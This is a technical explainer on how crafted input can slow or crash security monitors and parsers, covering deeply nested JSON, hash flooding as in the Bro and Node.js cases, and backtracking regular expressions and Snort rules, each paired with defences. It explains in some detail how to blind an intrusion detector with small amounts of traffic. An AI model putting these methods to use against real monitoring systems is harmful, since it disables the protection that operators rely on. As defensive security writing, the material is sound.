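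A limit on each part of a message doesn't limit the whole, and the same is true of archives that contain many files. OpenTelemetry-Go, a library that programs use to produce telemetry, had this fault until April 2026. It processed each value of a certain web request header separately, then combined the results. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-29181* (2026), a sender who supplied many values could multiply the processor time and memory required.

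### What JSON removes

JSON has no equivalent of entities or aliases. The standard that defines it, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), allows only strings, numbers, the words "true", "false" and "null", arrays (lists in square brackets) and objects (sets of named values in curly brackets). A document can't define a value in one place and refer to it in another, so everything in the parsed document has to appear in full in the text. The parsed version may take several times as much memory as the text, but doubling the text roughly doubles the memory.

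A receiver that accepts only JSON, rather than XML, avoids expansion by reference. The Kubernetes API server accepted both JSON and YAML, so even if most users sent only JSON, another sender could still submit a YAML document that expanded by reference.

JSON's grammar sets no limit on nesting, so an array can contain an array that contains another array, and so on indefinitely. XML elements and YAML lists can nest in the same way. Removing nesting from JSON would make it much less useful, since even the first example in Bray's standard, a description of an image with a thumbnail, has containers three levels deep.

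### How nesting uses up the stack

Deep nesting can exhaust the call stack of a recursive parser, which calls itself for each level. ArduinoJson, a JSON library for small devices, works this way, and its manual warns that an attacker could overflow the stack with a document containing many opening brackets (ArduinoJson).

Each call occupies a block of stack called a frame, which becomes free again when the parser reaches the closing bracket. A million short arrays side by side therefore need very little stack, because the parser finishes each one before it starts the next. A million nested arrays, however, need a million frames at once.

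On a 64-bit machine, Go's stack can grow to 1 GB by default. Go's developers report that this allowed about 2.8 million levels of recursive parsing in *encoding/json*, or roughly 360 bytes of stack per level. The sender needs only one byte per level to open an array, or five to open an object and give its first value a one-letter name.

Most programs have far less stack than this. lovasoa notes in *bad json parsers* that the call stack is usually several orders of magnitude smaller than the machine's memory. With 8 MB of stack and frames the size of Go's, a parser would fail at about 22,000 levels, so 22 kB of opening brackets would be enough. The document wouldn't need to be valid JSON, because the stack would overflow before the parser could discover that the closing brackets are missing.

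A time limit of several seconds would stop a long entity expansion but not this failure, because a computer can read 22 kB in well under a millisecond. A limit on the program's total memory doesn't help either, since 8 MB is an ordinary amount for a program to use.

### Why a crash differs from a slow parse

A monitor that takes ten seconds to parse a document falls ten seconds behind. It keeps its tables of connections and failed logins, and afterwards it can process whatever is still in the buffer. The operator can also set a time limit so that the monitor abandons the document sooner.

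A monitor that crashes loses everything it held only in memory, including those tables and any records in its buffer. If it reads the same document after restarting, it crashes again. A crash is easier to notice than a monitor stuck on one document, because the operating system reports that the process has ended, while a stuck monitor may just look busy.

Whether deep nesting causes a crash depends partly on the programming language. Python counts nested calls and raises an error when they reach a set limit, usually before the stack runs out. A program that catches this error can discard the document and carry on, but many programs don't catch it. Binary formats can have this problem as well as text formats. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-4565*, deeply nested messages in Protocol Buffers, Google's binary format for exchanging records between programs, could exceed Python's limit and crash the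 program reading them. Version 6.31.1 fixed this. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-4565* adds that the fault affected only the version of the library written entirely in Python, which the standard Python packages don't use by default, and that it was a variant of an earlier fault in the Java version.

Elasticsearch, a search engine in which many organisations store their logs, treats a stack overflow as unrecoverable and deliberately shuts down the affected node (one running copy of the program) (Elastic). This is defensible, since a program can't be sure its data is still consistent after such a failure, but it lets a single request that causes an overflow stop the work of everyone using that node.

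### Recent faults in log and monitoring software

Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, announced several faults of this kind in 2026. In one, a user with read-only access to a single index (a collection of stored records) could crash the node by sending a deeply nested search request. Elastic had not limited the depth of such requests and offered no workaround other than updating. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-72647* (2026) lists a publication date of 13 August and a severity of 6.5 out of 10. Elastic reported that a similar fault caused a complete outage in single-node installations and repeated restarts in larger clusters.

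Elasticsearch had a configurable limit on input length but did not apply it to one type of search pattern, so a small request containing a deeply nested pattern could terminate a node (Elastic).

These faults all required a search request, so a monitored machine that can only send its logs to Elasticsearch could not have exploited them, although an attacker with an analyst's stolen password could have. Another fault in the same series let anyone with permission to add documents submit a small one that tied up, for a disproportionate time, one of the limited number of worker threads that process new documents (Elastic). This slowed indexing but did not bring down the node. The fault may matter more for a monitor than its milder effect suggests, because sources of telemetry have permission to add documents.

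In Wazuh, an open-source security monitor, deeply nested input caused slow processing instead of a crash. *CVE-2026-74039 Detail* (2026), published in August by NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, describes how certain logged-in users could send JSON nested to any depth and use up the processor time of Wazuh's management interface. The entry lists the effect as a loss of service for the interface's other users. It mentions no effect on the processing of security events, so the monitor may have continued to raise alerts while its administrators could not change its settings.

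The versions of the network monitor Suricata with the quadratic slowdown in header parsing could also crash with a stack overflow while decompressing web traffic. OSV's *CVE-2026-22260* (2026) attributes the crash to infinite recursion and rates it 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.3 for the slowdown. Operators who could not update could avoid the crash by keeping the default limits on how much of each web request and response Suricata inspects, so the operators at risk were those who had changed them, perhaps to inspect more traffic.

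### Depth limits and their defaults

A depth limit takes little computation to enforce. The parser adds one to a counter at each opening bracket, subtracts one at each closing bracket, and stops if the counter exceeds the limit, without reading the rest of the document.

In the JSON standard, Bray writes that "An implementation may set limits on the maximum depth of nesting" but does not require a limit or give a number. The standard also sets no minimum depth that parsers must support, as Jansson's *RFC Conformance* notes in explaining Jansson's own limit. Developers have chosen very different limits. Boost.JSON, a C++ library, allows 32 levels (C++ Alliance's *parse_options::max_depth*), while Go allows 10,000.

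The last column below estimates the stack each default would use at 360 bytes per level, the figure derived from Go. Actual frame sizes differ between parsers and languages.

| Parser | Language | Default maximum depth | Stack at 360 bytes a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduinoJson | C++ | 10 | 3.6 kB |
| Boost.JSON | C++ | 32 | 12 kB |
| Jackson, from version 2.15.0 | Java | 1,000 | 360 kB |
| Jansson | C | 2,048 | 740 kB |
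| Go | Go | 10,000 | 3.6 MB |

A nesting limit is safe only if the stack can hold that many levels. Go's developers chose 10,000 as a balance between preventing overflow and accepting legitimate documents, and their tests reached more than 100 times that depth. In a program with a 1 MB stack and frames of similar size, the same limit would not prevent a crash, because the stack would run out at about 2,800 levels.

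Jackson, a widely used JSON library for Java, had no depth limit before version 2.15.0. A deeply nested document could overflow the stack, and NVD's *CVE-2025-52999 Detail* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10. Version 2.15.0 and later stop at 1,000 levels and report an error the program can handle. For users who cannot update, NVD recommends not parsing files from untrusted sources, but a monitor has to parse input from the party it watches.

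Because default nesting limits differ, one correct parser can accept a document that another rejects. A web service written in Go can parse and act on JSON nested 1,500 levels deep, but a monitor that uses Jackson rejects the same document unless its operator has raised the limit. The rejection protects the monitor but leaves the contents unexamined, so the monitor should record the rejection itself as a suspicious event.

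Another defence is to write a parser that doesn't call itself. It keeps its own list of open brackets in ordinary memory, using one byte per level, which is more than enough to record whether each bracket belongs to an array or an object. 22,000 levels then take 22 kB instead of 8 MB of stack, so the parser can handle extremely deep documents.

This protects only the parser, though. The functions that later copy, compare or print the document often call themselves for each level too. Before version 1.8.2, jq, a command-line program for processing JSON, could crash when comparing two deeply nested arrays because the comparison was recursive (GCVE's *CWE-674*). Without a depth limit, a parser that can handle any depth may therefore just move the crash to a later stage.

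A depth limit in the parser doesn't cover structures that a program creates after parsing. In Elasticsearch, a request to test a processing pipeline could create a structure that contained itself. A component that later processed this structure called itself until the node crashed (Elastic). The incoming document didn't have to be deeply nested, so checking its depth would not have been enough. The component needed its own limit on recursion depth.

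## Hash flooding

Most programs keep their tables, such as a monitor's counts of failed logins, in hash tables. A lookup in a hash table normally takes about the same short time whether it holds a hundred entries or a million, which is why programs use them. Hash flooding means sending entries chosen to make those lookups slow. The attack takes thousands of entries, in one document or spread over many packets, and each looks ordinary on its own.

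### Buckets and collisions

A hash table keeps its entries in numbered buckets. Each entry has a key, such as a user name. A hash function turns the key into a number, and the program divides that number by the number of buckets and uses the remainder to pick a bucket. To find the entry, the program repeats the calculation and looks only in that bucket.

Two keys collide if they land in the same bucket. In a common design, each bucket stores its entries in a list called a chain. Before adding a new key, the program compares it with every entry in the chain to check whether the key is already present.

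Suppose a table has eight buckets, its keys are whole numbers, and its hash function leaves them unchanged. The keys 3, 4, 5 and 6 each get their own bucket. The keys 3, 11, 19 and 27 all leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 8, so they share one bucket, and adding the last of them takes three comparisons.

If *n* keys all collide, the first takes no comparisons, the second takes one, and the last takes *n* − 1. The total is

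0 + 1 + … + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2,

or about half of *n*². For 65,536 keys, that is 2,147,450,880 comparisons. If the same number of keys spread randomly over 65,536 buckets, the total would be only about 33,000. The colliding keys take up no more space than the others but require about 65,000 times as many comparisons.

Keys practically never all land in the same bucket by accident. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, give the probability of this for *n* random keys and *b* buckets as (1/*b*)ⁿ⁻¹. That is 1 in 512 for four keys and eight buckets, and negligible for tables of realistic size.

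### Three conditions for an attack

Crosby and Wallach list three conditions for deliberately causing the worst case. The hash function must be deterministic and known to the attacker. The attacker must be able to predict or supply all the input to that function. The program must accept enough of this input for the slowdown to matter.

A monitor can easily meet all three conditions. Anyone can read the hash function of an open-source monitor, many of its tables use keys taken from telemetry, and it is designed to accept large amounts of telemetry.

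The effect varied widely between the programs they tested. Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, took 14.57 minutes to load about 143,000 colliding web addresses and 10.55 minutes to load random ones, a difference of only 1.7 milliseconds per request. The programming language Perl slowed down far more. Version 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds to store about 90,000 short strings that collided under its hash function. Version 5.8.0, which had a different hash function, stored the same strings in under two seconds, but took 6,838 seconds to store a set designed to collide under the new function.

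### The Bro experiment

Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, Paxson's network monitor, through its port-scan detector. A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine, and intruders often try many ports to see which ones respond. To detect these scans, Bro kept a hash table keyed by each packet's source address and destination port.

Bro's hash function combined the source address and the port using XOR, a simple operation on pairs of bits that makes collisions easy to work out. The address and port together have 48 bits and the hash value has 32, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different keys share each hash value. To use them all, an attacker would have to forge source addresses, and some internet providers prevent this.

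Bro, the monitor, ran on a Linux computer with two 450 MHz Pentium II processors and 768 MB of memory, though it could use only one processor. A laptop sent it packets over an otherwise idle network. Crosby and Wallach turned on only port-scan detection, so Bro would have had more work to do in normal use.

In the first test, Bro read packets offline, as fast as it could process them. About 65,000 random packets took 0.86 minutes of processor time. The same number of colliding packets took 44.50 minutes, of which Bro spent 43.78 in its hash-table code. Its speed fell from about 1,200 packets a second to 24. Dividing the hash-table time by 2.1 billion comparisons gives about 1.2 microseconds per comparison.

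They then sent packets live, at several speeds, and measured how many Bro lost.

| Bandwidth | Packets sent | Packets dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 16 kb/s | 192k | 31% |
| 16 kb/s, reordered | 128k | 71% |
| 64 kb/s | 320k | 75% |
| 160 kb/s | 320k | 78% |

Reordering the packets made Bro search further along the chain before it found a matching entry, which more than doubled the losses without using more bandwidth. An ordinary flood would have needed more than 400 kb/s, about 25 times the attack's bandwidth, to exceed Bro's normal capacity.

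Nearly all the traffic in these runs was part of the attack, so the percentages don't directly measure missed intrusions. But the operating system dropped the packets before Bro examined them, so it would probably have dropped an intruder's packets too.

### Falling behind and catching up

Bro's packet loss rate varied over time. As the chain grew, each packet took longer to process, until packets were arriving faster than Bro could handle them. The operating system queued the waiting packets, and the delay between a packet's arrival and its processing began to rise.

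When the queue was full, the operating system started dropping packets. Bro lost almost all new traffic while it worked through its backlog. Once it caught up, the drops stopped and the cycle began again with a longer chain, so the next delay was greater.

The cycle arose because Bro added an entry only after waiting for a reply to the packet and receiving none. The wait was normally five minutes, but Crosby and Wallach cut it to 30 seconds to shorten their tests. They expected the normal setting to produce longer cycles and larger delays, because ten times as many unprocessed events would build up.

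The time per comparison explains why the slower attack took longer to work. At 160 kb/s, 500 packets arrived each second, so Bro had two milliseconds to process each one. At 1.2 microseconds per comparison, searching a chain of about 1,600 entries would take that long. At 16 kb/s, Bro had 20 milliseconds per packet, enough to search about 16,000 entries. Crosby and Wallach report that Bro began to drop traffic within 30 seconds at the higher speed and within seven minutes at the lower one, which roughly fits this estimate.

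Bro also stalled, for much longer, when it rehashed a table. Programs usually rehash when a hash table gets too full, adding buckets and reinserting all the entries. Bro reinserted them with its normal insertion routine, which compared each key with the whole chain. The extra buckets did not shorten the chain because the attack keys had identical hash values and still landed in the same bucket. Rehashing took four minutes for about 32,000 attack entries and 20 minutes for about 64,000. Crosby and Wallach had filled the table in advance to keep rehashing out of their main measurements.

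They considered a 20-minute stall extremely potent but not necessarily easy to exploit, because an attacker would have to know exactly when it was happening. Such stalls would also be rare, since Bro would rehash at most 12 times as the table grew from 32,000 entries to 64 million.

### Trees, secret seeds and limits

One remedy is to replace the hash table with a balanced tree, which keeps its keys in order and rearranges itself so that no key is too far from the top. One kind, the red-black tree, needs at most about 32 comparisons to find a key among 65,536. Adding that many keys therefore takes no more than about two million comparisons, whatever keys the sender chooses. In ordinary use, though, a lookup takes more comparisons than in a hash table, where one or two are often enough.

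Another remedy keeps the hash table but makes its hash function unpredictable. The Perl results show why this works, since strings that took one version almost two hours were harmless to a version with a different hash function. If a program picks its function at random each time it starts, an attacker can't prepare colliding inputs for it. Programmers usually do this by writing one function that takes a secret random number, called a key, salt or seed, as a second input.

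Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, which dates from 1979. A universal family is a set of hash functions in which any two different keys collide under only a small fraction of the functions. In one such family, the program splits the key into pieces *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and calculates

*h* = (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*ₖ*x*ₖ) mod *p*,

where *p* is a large prime number, "mod" means the remainder after division, and the program chooses the numbers *a*₀ to *a*ₖ at random when it starts.

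Crosby and Wallach measured the speed of universal hashing on 12-byte keys. Their fastest universal function processed 33 MB a second, compared with 50 MB for plain XOR. The difference is about 0.12 microseconds per key, or about 0.15 milliseconds each second at 1,200 packets a second. XOR had a much larger advantage when all the data fitted in the processor's cache, but they thought that unlikely for newly arrived packets.

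A stronger hash function is not enough without a secret. The same paper reports that the 450 MHz computer could find about five colliding keys a second for a table with 512k buckets, even with cryptographic functions such as MD5. MD5 produces 128 bits, but the table uses only 19 of them to choose a bucket, so an attacker can find collisions by trial and error.

In *SipHash* (2012), Aumasson and Bernstein proposed a function of the same name for short inputs such as hash-table keys. It takes a 128-bit secret and needs 140 cycles for a 16-byte input, or about 40 nanoseconds on the 3.6 GHz processor they used. It also gives a stronger guarantee than universal hashing, which assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the chosen function. Aumasson and Bernstein intended SipHash's output to remain unpredictable even to an attacker who has seen its results for many inputs of their own choosing.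 They noted that Google's CityHash, though faster, did not meet this standard, because a practical attack could recover a 64-bit secret from it.

Linux has since adopted SipHash. Donenfeld's *SipHash*, part of the kernel documentation, recommends it in place of some older hash functions and tells programmers to always generate the secret from a cryptographically secure source.

A program can also limit how far it searches. Bernstein's DNS cache, which stores the network addresses of internet names, stops after 100 entries in a chain and treats the name as missing. With this limit, 65,536 colliding keys require at most about 6.5 million comparisons. Stopping early does little harm to the cache, because it can request the address from another server. But a monitor has no other copy of its counts, so if it stopped searching too early, it might treat a user's fiftieth failed login as the first.

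Limiting the size of the whole table helps only if the limit is low enough. Linux's table of recent network routes had a size limit, but Florian Weimer told Crosby and Wallach that 400 packets a second could still overload a server with four processors.

### From Bro to web languages

Crosby sent Bro's users a notice, *Devastating DoS attack on Bro via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*. He called the weakness critical and advised them to consider universal hashing. He also urged programmers to use an existing library, because it is "very easy to make silly mistakes" when writing their own secure algorithm.

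The problem attracted much wider attention in December 2011, when Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed that it affected PHP, Java, Python, Ruby and other languages used for websites. Web software commonly puts the fields of a submitted form into a hash table before the site's own code runs, so one request could deliver thousands of colliding field names. The following year, Aumasson and Bernstein called the finding a "rediscovery" of hash flooding.

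Many developers responded by adding random seeds. One affected program was V8, Google's JavaScript engine, which is used in the Chrome browser and in Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers. According to *V8 hash seed timing attack*, a post on Fedor Indutny's blog, V8's developers gave every hash table a seed chosen at random when the program starts. Hash flooding still returned several times, usually because of a problem with the seed.

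### Missing and repeated seeds

In 2017 Node.js had the fault again. To start faster, it loaded a saved copy of V8's initial memory, which included the hash seed, so every process running the same release used the same seed. An attacker could learn the seed from his own copy of that release. The first fix made Node.js noticeably slower to start. V8's *About that hash flooding vulnerability in Node.js…* explains how V8's developers later avoided the slowdown.

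Rules in the network monitor Suricata can compare traffic with datasets, which are lists of values such as suspicious domain names. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-47187* (2024) reports that versions before 7.0.7 never set the random seed for the hash table that holds these lists. As a result, loading a dataset could take far too long, and Suricata could slow down while handling traffic. MITRE's *Suricata datasets* (2024) rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10.

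Operators who could not update had to avoid datasets from untrusted sources and rules that track traffic in datasets. Avoiding those rules disables part of the monitor's detection. It is also the more relevant precaution here, because the rules can let a sender add values to the table by sending traffic.

Node.js 24 had another version of the problem in 2025. V8 had switched to a faster hash function, rapidhash, but its developers had left some of the hash constants fixed in the code. An attacker could therefore produce collisions without knowing the seed, according to the Node.js announcement that Solar Designer (2025) reproduced in *Node.js security updates for all active release lines, July 2025*. Node.js temporarily went back to a seeded function.

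Node.js rated this fault as high severity, but the V8 team did not consider it a security vulnerability. Cheung (2026) explains in *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* that in a browser the attack usually freezes one tab, which the user can close. On a server, one request can delay everyone else's, just as one slow record can delay the others in a monitor.

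### Keys that bypass the seed

The next fault in Node.js, fixed in March 2026, affected only strings that look like whole numbers, such as "1234". V8 used the number itself as the hash value, with no seed, so collisions were easy to predict. In *NodeJS Security Releases fixes High, 5 Medium, 2 Low severity issues*, Schaumann (2026) relayed the project's warning that the most common trigger was parsing JSON from an attacker, because the parser automatically puts short strings into the affected table.

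Cheung reports that about 2 MB of JSON could occupy a powerful MacBook for about half a minute. Limiting request size can greatly shorten the delay. If the work grows with the square of the input size, 100 kB would take only about 75 milliseconds. Express, a popular web framework for Node.js, limits requests to 100 kB by default, and Cheung gives it as an example of a server on which the extreme slowdown can't be reproduced consistently.

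V8 stored the number itself in the hash value because reading it from there is faster than parsing the string again when a program needs the number. The replacement therefore had to be unpredictable to an attacker but easy for V8 to reverse.

The simplest idea was to XOR each number with a secret, but this doesn't separate colliding keys. In the eight-bucket table described earlier, 3, 11, 19 and 27 all land in bucket 3. XOR with a secret value of 5 turns them into 6, 14, 22 and 30, which all land in bucket 6. The secret only hides from the attacker which bucket they share. Each bit of the result depends on only one bit of the original number, so numbers that end in the same bits still end in matching bits after the XOR.

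Cheung's team instead chose a method that repeatedly mixes a number's upper bits into its lower ones and multiplies the result by secret numbers. They checked how evenly a change in one input bit spread through the output, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1,000 means no spreading. XOR scored 1,000. Two rounds of mixing averaged 7.9 over 50 random sets of secrets, but the worst set scored 40. Three rounds averaged 0.5, with a worst score of 1.7, so they used three.

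The extra work changed the results of four standard speed tests by at most 0.2%. Cheung cautions that the spreading test is only a rough check, and that the defence also requires that attackers cannot see the multipliers or the hash values.

### Seeds that attackers can guess or measure

A seed also fails if it has too few possible values. The XML parser Expat used only 4 to 8 random bytes for its seed until version 2.8.0 raised this to 16 in April 2026, as Pipping explains in *Expat 2.8.0 released, includes security fixes*. Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion values, which an ordinary computer can search quickly if the attacker can check each guess. Sixteen bytes allow about 3 × 10³⁸, which is far too many to search.

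Users had to update both Expat and Python to fully protect Python programs. In May, Ulbrych (2026) announced in *The expat and elementtree parsers use insufficient entropy for XML hash-flooding protection* that two of Python's XML modules also used too little randomness for Expat's protection. Pipping (2026) confirmed in a reply that both updates were needed and thought this deserved more emphasis.

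Expat soon had another seed problem. Version 2.8.0 had added support for getentropy, which supplies random bytes on many systems. Versions 2.8.2 and 2.8.3 misread the return value that shows whether getentropy succeeded, so the seed had too little randomness (NVD's *CVE-2026-76956 Detail*). The fault mattered only where Expat had no other good source of random bytes. Pipping (2026) announced the fix on 31 August in *libexpat 2.8.4 fixes 4 vulnerabilities* and gave the fault's severity as 5.9 out of 10.

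The same release fixed a more severe fault, rated 7.5, in which looking up XML attributes took quadratic time. Pipping warned that compression could greatly shrink the document needed to exploit it.

Even a long, properly random seed can leak through response times. An attacker sends different sets of keys, measures how long the server takes to answer, and learns something about which keys collide. Indutny first tried this against Node.js from a program on the same machine, and he and the V8 team decided that such a limited attack was not yet worth pursuing. He returned to the idea about a year later in *HashWick V8 Vulnerability*, where he called the results "murky" but considered all V8 versions of the time vulnerable. Cheung argues that network delays and other activity on a server usually make such measurements impractical for a remote attacker.

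A one-way link helps keep a random seed secret, because the sender receives no responses whose timing could reveal it. It doesn't protect a monitor that has no seed or uses the same seed in every copy, because an attacker can compute colliding keys in advance on their own machine.

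## Regular expressions and rules that backtrack

Once a monitor has parsed a record and updated its tables, it compares the record with its rules. Many rules contain regular expressions, which are patterns that describe a set of texts. For example, the pattern `ab*c` matches an "a", then any number of "b"s, then a "c". *SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on slow regular expressions, lists intrusion detectors, web application firewalls and logging tools among the systems that use regular expressions.

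A regular-expression engine compares a pattern with a text. In many engines, some patterns take far more than linear time on certain texts. Deliberately supplying such a text is called regular-expression denial of service, or ReDoS. Crosby and Wallach drew attention to it in 2003, the year they stalled Bro with colliding keys. Davis, Servant and Lee report in *Using Selective Memoization to Defeat Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)* that 30% to 40% of software projects use regular expressions, and that up to 10% of those expressions can take more than linear time.

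### One path at a time

Most programming languages match regular expressions with a backtracking engine. When a pattern allows several ways to continue, the engine tries one and saves the others. If that one fails, the engine goes back to the last saved alternative and continues from there.

The textbook bad case is `(a|a)+`. The bar means "or" and the plus sign means "one or more times", so the pattern matches any run of "a"s. The two alternatives are identical, which is pointless in practice but makes the steps easy to count. Suppose the pattern must match all of "aab". The engine can match each "a" with either alternative, so four paths lead to the "b", and all of them fail there. The engine doesn't record that these paths reach the same place, so it tries all four.

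Every further "a" doubles the number of paths. For *k* letters before the "b", the engine compares a letter with an alternative

2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁺¹ = 2ᵏ⁺² − 2

times. The last column of the table shows the comparisons needed by an engine that follows all paths together, the method described in the next part.

| "a"s before the "b" | Paths | Comparisons with backtracking | Comparisons, all paths together |
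|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,094 | 22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,302 | 42 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 4.3 billion | 62 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 82 |

At a billion comparisons a second, 30 letters take about four seconds and 40 letters take 73 minutes.

A text made only of "a"s matches quickly because the first path the matcher tries succeeds. The slow texts nearly match and then fail, so a record that slows a monitor's rule in this way usually doesn't trigger that rule's alert.

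Slow patterns in real software tend to be less obvious. In `a*a*`, either part can match any of the "a"s, so the engine tries every way of dividing them between the two. The work therefore grows with the square of the text's length.

In 2016, a pattern whose matching time grew quadratically with the length of the input took the question site Stack Overflow offline for 34 minutes. The site used the pattern to remove spaces from the ends of lines, and somebody posted a text with about 20,000 blank characters in a row. The engine started at the first blank, ran through the rest, found that the line did not end there, and started again from the second, for a total of 20,000 + 19,999 + … + 1, or about 200 million, checks. Davis and colleagues add that the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, treated the slow pages as a sign of failure and marked the servers as offline. *On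 the Complexity of the Matching Problem of Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (Kumabe and Uezato, 2026) cites this outage and Cloudflare's in 2019, neither of which involved an attacker, as evidence against the common belief that only exponential patterns are dangerous.

### All paths together

Ken Thompson published an alternative to backtracking in 1968. It turns the pattern into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as each letter arrives. The engine reads the text once and keeps a list of every state it could be in, listing each state only once even if two paths reach it. For `(a|a)+`, the engine makes two comparisons per letter however long the text is.

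For a given pattern, matching time is therefore proportional to the length of the text. A complicated pattern can still be slow to match, because each letter may require work for every pair of states. Patterns that count repetitions can need particularly large automata, which take time to build and memory to store.

Languages such as Perl, Python, Java and PHP followed a backtracking design by Henry Spencer. Davis and colleagues write that Spencer knew of Thompson's method but chose backtracking because it was simpler to program and could support more features.

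An attack through a regular expression requires that the victim use an engine that can be slow, that the pattern be slow on that engine, and that untrusted text reach the pattern. A monitor can hardly avoid the last condition, since its rules exist to examine text from outside. Whether it meets the other two depends on its engine and its rules.

### Backtracking between the conditions of a rule

Rules can also backtrack outside the regular-expression engine. Smith, Estan and Jha (2006) found this in Snort, the open-source network monitor, in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*. A Snort rule lists conditions that a packet must satisfy in order. Many conditions search for a string or regular expression, sometimes only in the part of the packet after the previous match. A packet may contain several matches, so if a later condition fails, Snort has to go back and try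 the next one.

The paper illustrates this with a made-up rule for a fault in an audio player. The rule has five conditions:

1. The packet contains "fmt=".
2. "mp3" or "ogg" follows immediately.
3. The packet contains "player=".
4. ".exe" or ".com" appears somewhere after that.
5. "overflow" appears later still.

Suppose a packet contains three matches for each of the first four conditions but no "overflow". Snort checks condition 1 once and finds three matches, so it checks condition 2 three times. Each check succeeds, so it checks condition 3 three times. Each of those checks finds three matches, so Snort checks condition 4 nine times and condition 5 27 times. It makes 43 checks before it concludes that the rule doesn't match.

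In general, if the strings occur *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ times, Snort checks the last condition *n*₁ × *n*₂ × *n*₃ times. The number of times each string can occur is proportional to the packet's length, *n*, and each check of the last condition may read the rest of the packet. With *k* conditions that can match in many places, the work is therefore of order *nᵏ*. In the audio player rule, *k* is 4 because condition 2 can match in only one place for each "fmt=", so doubling the packet's length multiplies the work by 2⁴ = 16.

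Snort itself can double the length of the input it matches, because it first joins consecutive packets of a message. When Smith and colleagues tested a real mail rule, joining two packets made processing take almost 16 times as long.

About 8% of the more than 3,800 rules were susceptible to some degree. The team measured the effect with Snort 2.4.3 on a computer with a 2 GHz Pentium 4 processor. Snort took an average of 20.6 seconds per gigabyte to process ordinary traffic recorded at a university. It took 30.9 million seconds per gigabyte, or nearly a year, to process packets aimed at the worst mail rule. That is 1.5 million times as long as for average traffic and about 233,000 times as long as for ordinary mail traffic, which Snort processes more slowly than average. Attacks on the other rules that the team reported on slowed Snort by factors of roughly 900 to 300,000 relative to average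 traffic.

### Three hundred intrusions

Smith and colleagues then tested whether Snort would miss real intrusions. They attempted one every second for five minutes, using an exploit from the Nimda worm that Snort normally recognises, amid 10 Mb/s of background traffic. Some runs also included packets aimed at a slow mail rule.

| Traffic aimed at the slow rule | Memoization | Intrusions detected, out of 300 |
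|---|---|---|
| None | No | 300 |
| 0.4 kb/s | No | 220 or 222 |
| 1.6 kb/s | No | 6 |
| 2.4 kb/s | No | 4 |
| 4.0 kb/s | No | 0 |
| 0.8 kb/s on average, in one initial burst | No | 0 |
| 4.0 kb/s | Yes | 300 |
| 0.8 kb/s on average, in one initial burst | Yes | 300 |

The paper gives two detection counts for the 0.4 kb/s run, 220 in its table and 222 in its text. The text also gives the share of intrusions Snort missed as a third, but by either count it was about a quarter. This hardly affects the result, since four times as much attack traffic reduced detections to six.

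The strongest attacks used at most 4.0 kb/s, or 0.04% of the background traffic, so monitoring bandwidth would not have revealed them. Snort showed almost no sign of trouble either, apart from high processor use and an occasional port-scan warning about the mail connection.

Such a small amount of traffic was enough because each packet took so long to process. At the rate measured for one packet of the worst mail attack, processing 1,500 bytes takes about three seconds.

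The experiment tested one version of Snort on one computer. Snort's developers have since confirmed the attack and adopted the team's fix, so the numbers don't apply to current versions. But Smith and colleagues counted intrusions that a working monitor would have reported, whereas the Bro experiment measured only dropped packets.

### Memoization

The fix was memoization, which means storing a result so that a program doesn't have to repeat the work. In the audio player example, Snort checks condition 5 a total of 27 times but from only three different places in the packet. If a check from one place has failed to complete the rule, repeating it from the same place will fail too. The improved matcher records each combination of condition and starting place it tries, and skips any it has already tried.

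This reduces the 43 checks to 13. Two further improvements rely on the form of the conditions. Condition 3 searches the whole packet regardless of where condition 2 matched, so Snort need not return to conditions 1 and 2 once they have succeeded. That leaves nine checks. A search that starts later in the packet can find only matches that a search for the same string from an earlier point would have found. Skipping these later searches leaves five checks, one per condition.

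| Condition | Original | With memoization | With separate groups too | Without later searches too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "fmt=" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. "mp3" or "ogg" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. "player=" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. ".exe" or ".com" | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5. "overflow" | 27 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 13 | 9 | 5 |

With memoization alone, the work for a rule with *k* conditions is of order *kn*² rather than linear, because each condition can start from at most *n* places and read up to *n* bytes each time. For four conditions and a 1,500-byte packet, that is about 9 million steps, compared with 5 trillion for *n*⁴, ignoring constant factors.

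The measurements below, in seconds per gigabyte, show how much the two improvements added for different kinds of traffic.

| Traffic | Ordinary | Attack, original Snort | Attack, memoization only | Attack, with both improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail (SMTP) | 132.8 | 30,933,874 | 2,192 | 126.4 |
| Oracle database | 110.5 | 6,220,768 | 3,666 | 174.0 |
| Internet chat (IRC) | 14.6 | 1,956,858 | 1,170 | 87.6 |
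| Windows file sharing (NetBIOS) | 729.7 | 357,777 | 57,173 | 122.0 |

With memoization alone, the NetBIOS attack still took about 2,800 times as long to process as average traffic. With all the improvements, every attack took less than nine times as long, and some packets were faster to process than ordinary traffic of the same kind.

Memoization increased Snort's memory use by less than 0.1% in the experiments. It needs one bit for each byte of the largest packet, for every condition in a rule except the first. For a 3,000-byte packet and a rule with ten conditions, that comes to about 3.4 kilobytes.

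Smith and colleagues compared memoization with abandoning or restarting work that takes too long, as Bro's watchdog does. Abandoning or restarting work guarantees some minimum speed, but detection lapses each time this happens. Memoization gives exactly the same results as the original matcher, so the operator doesn't have to give up detection for speed.

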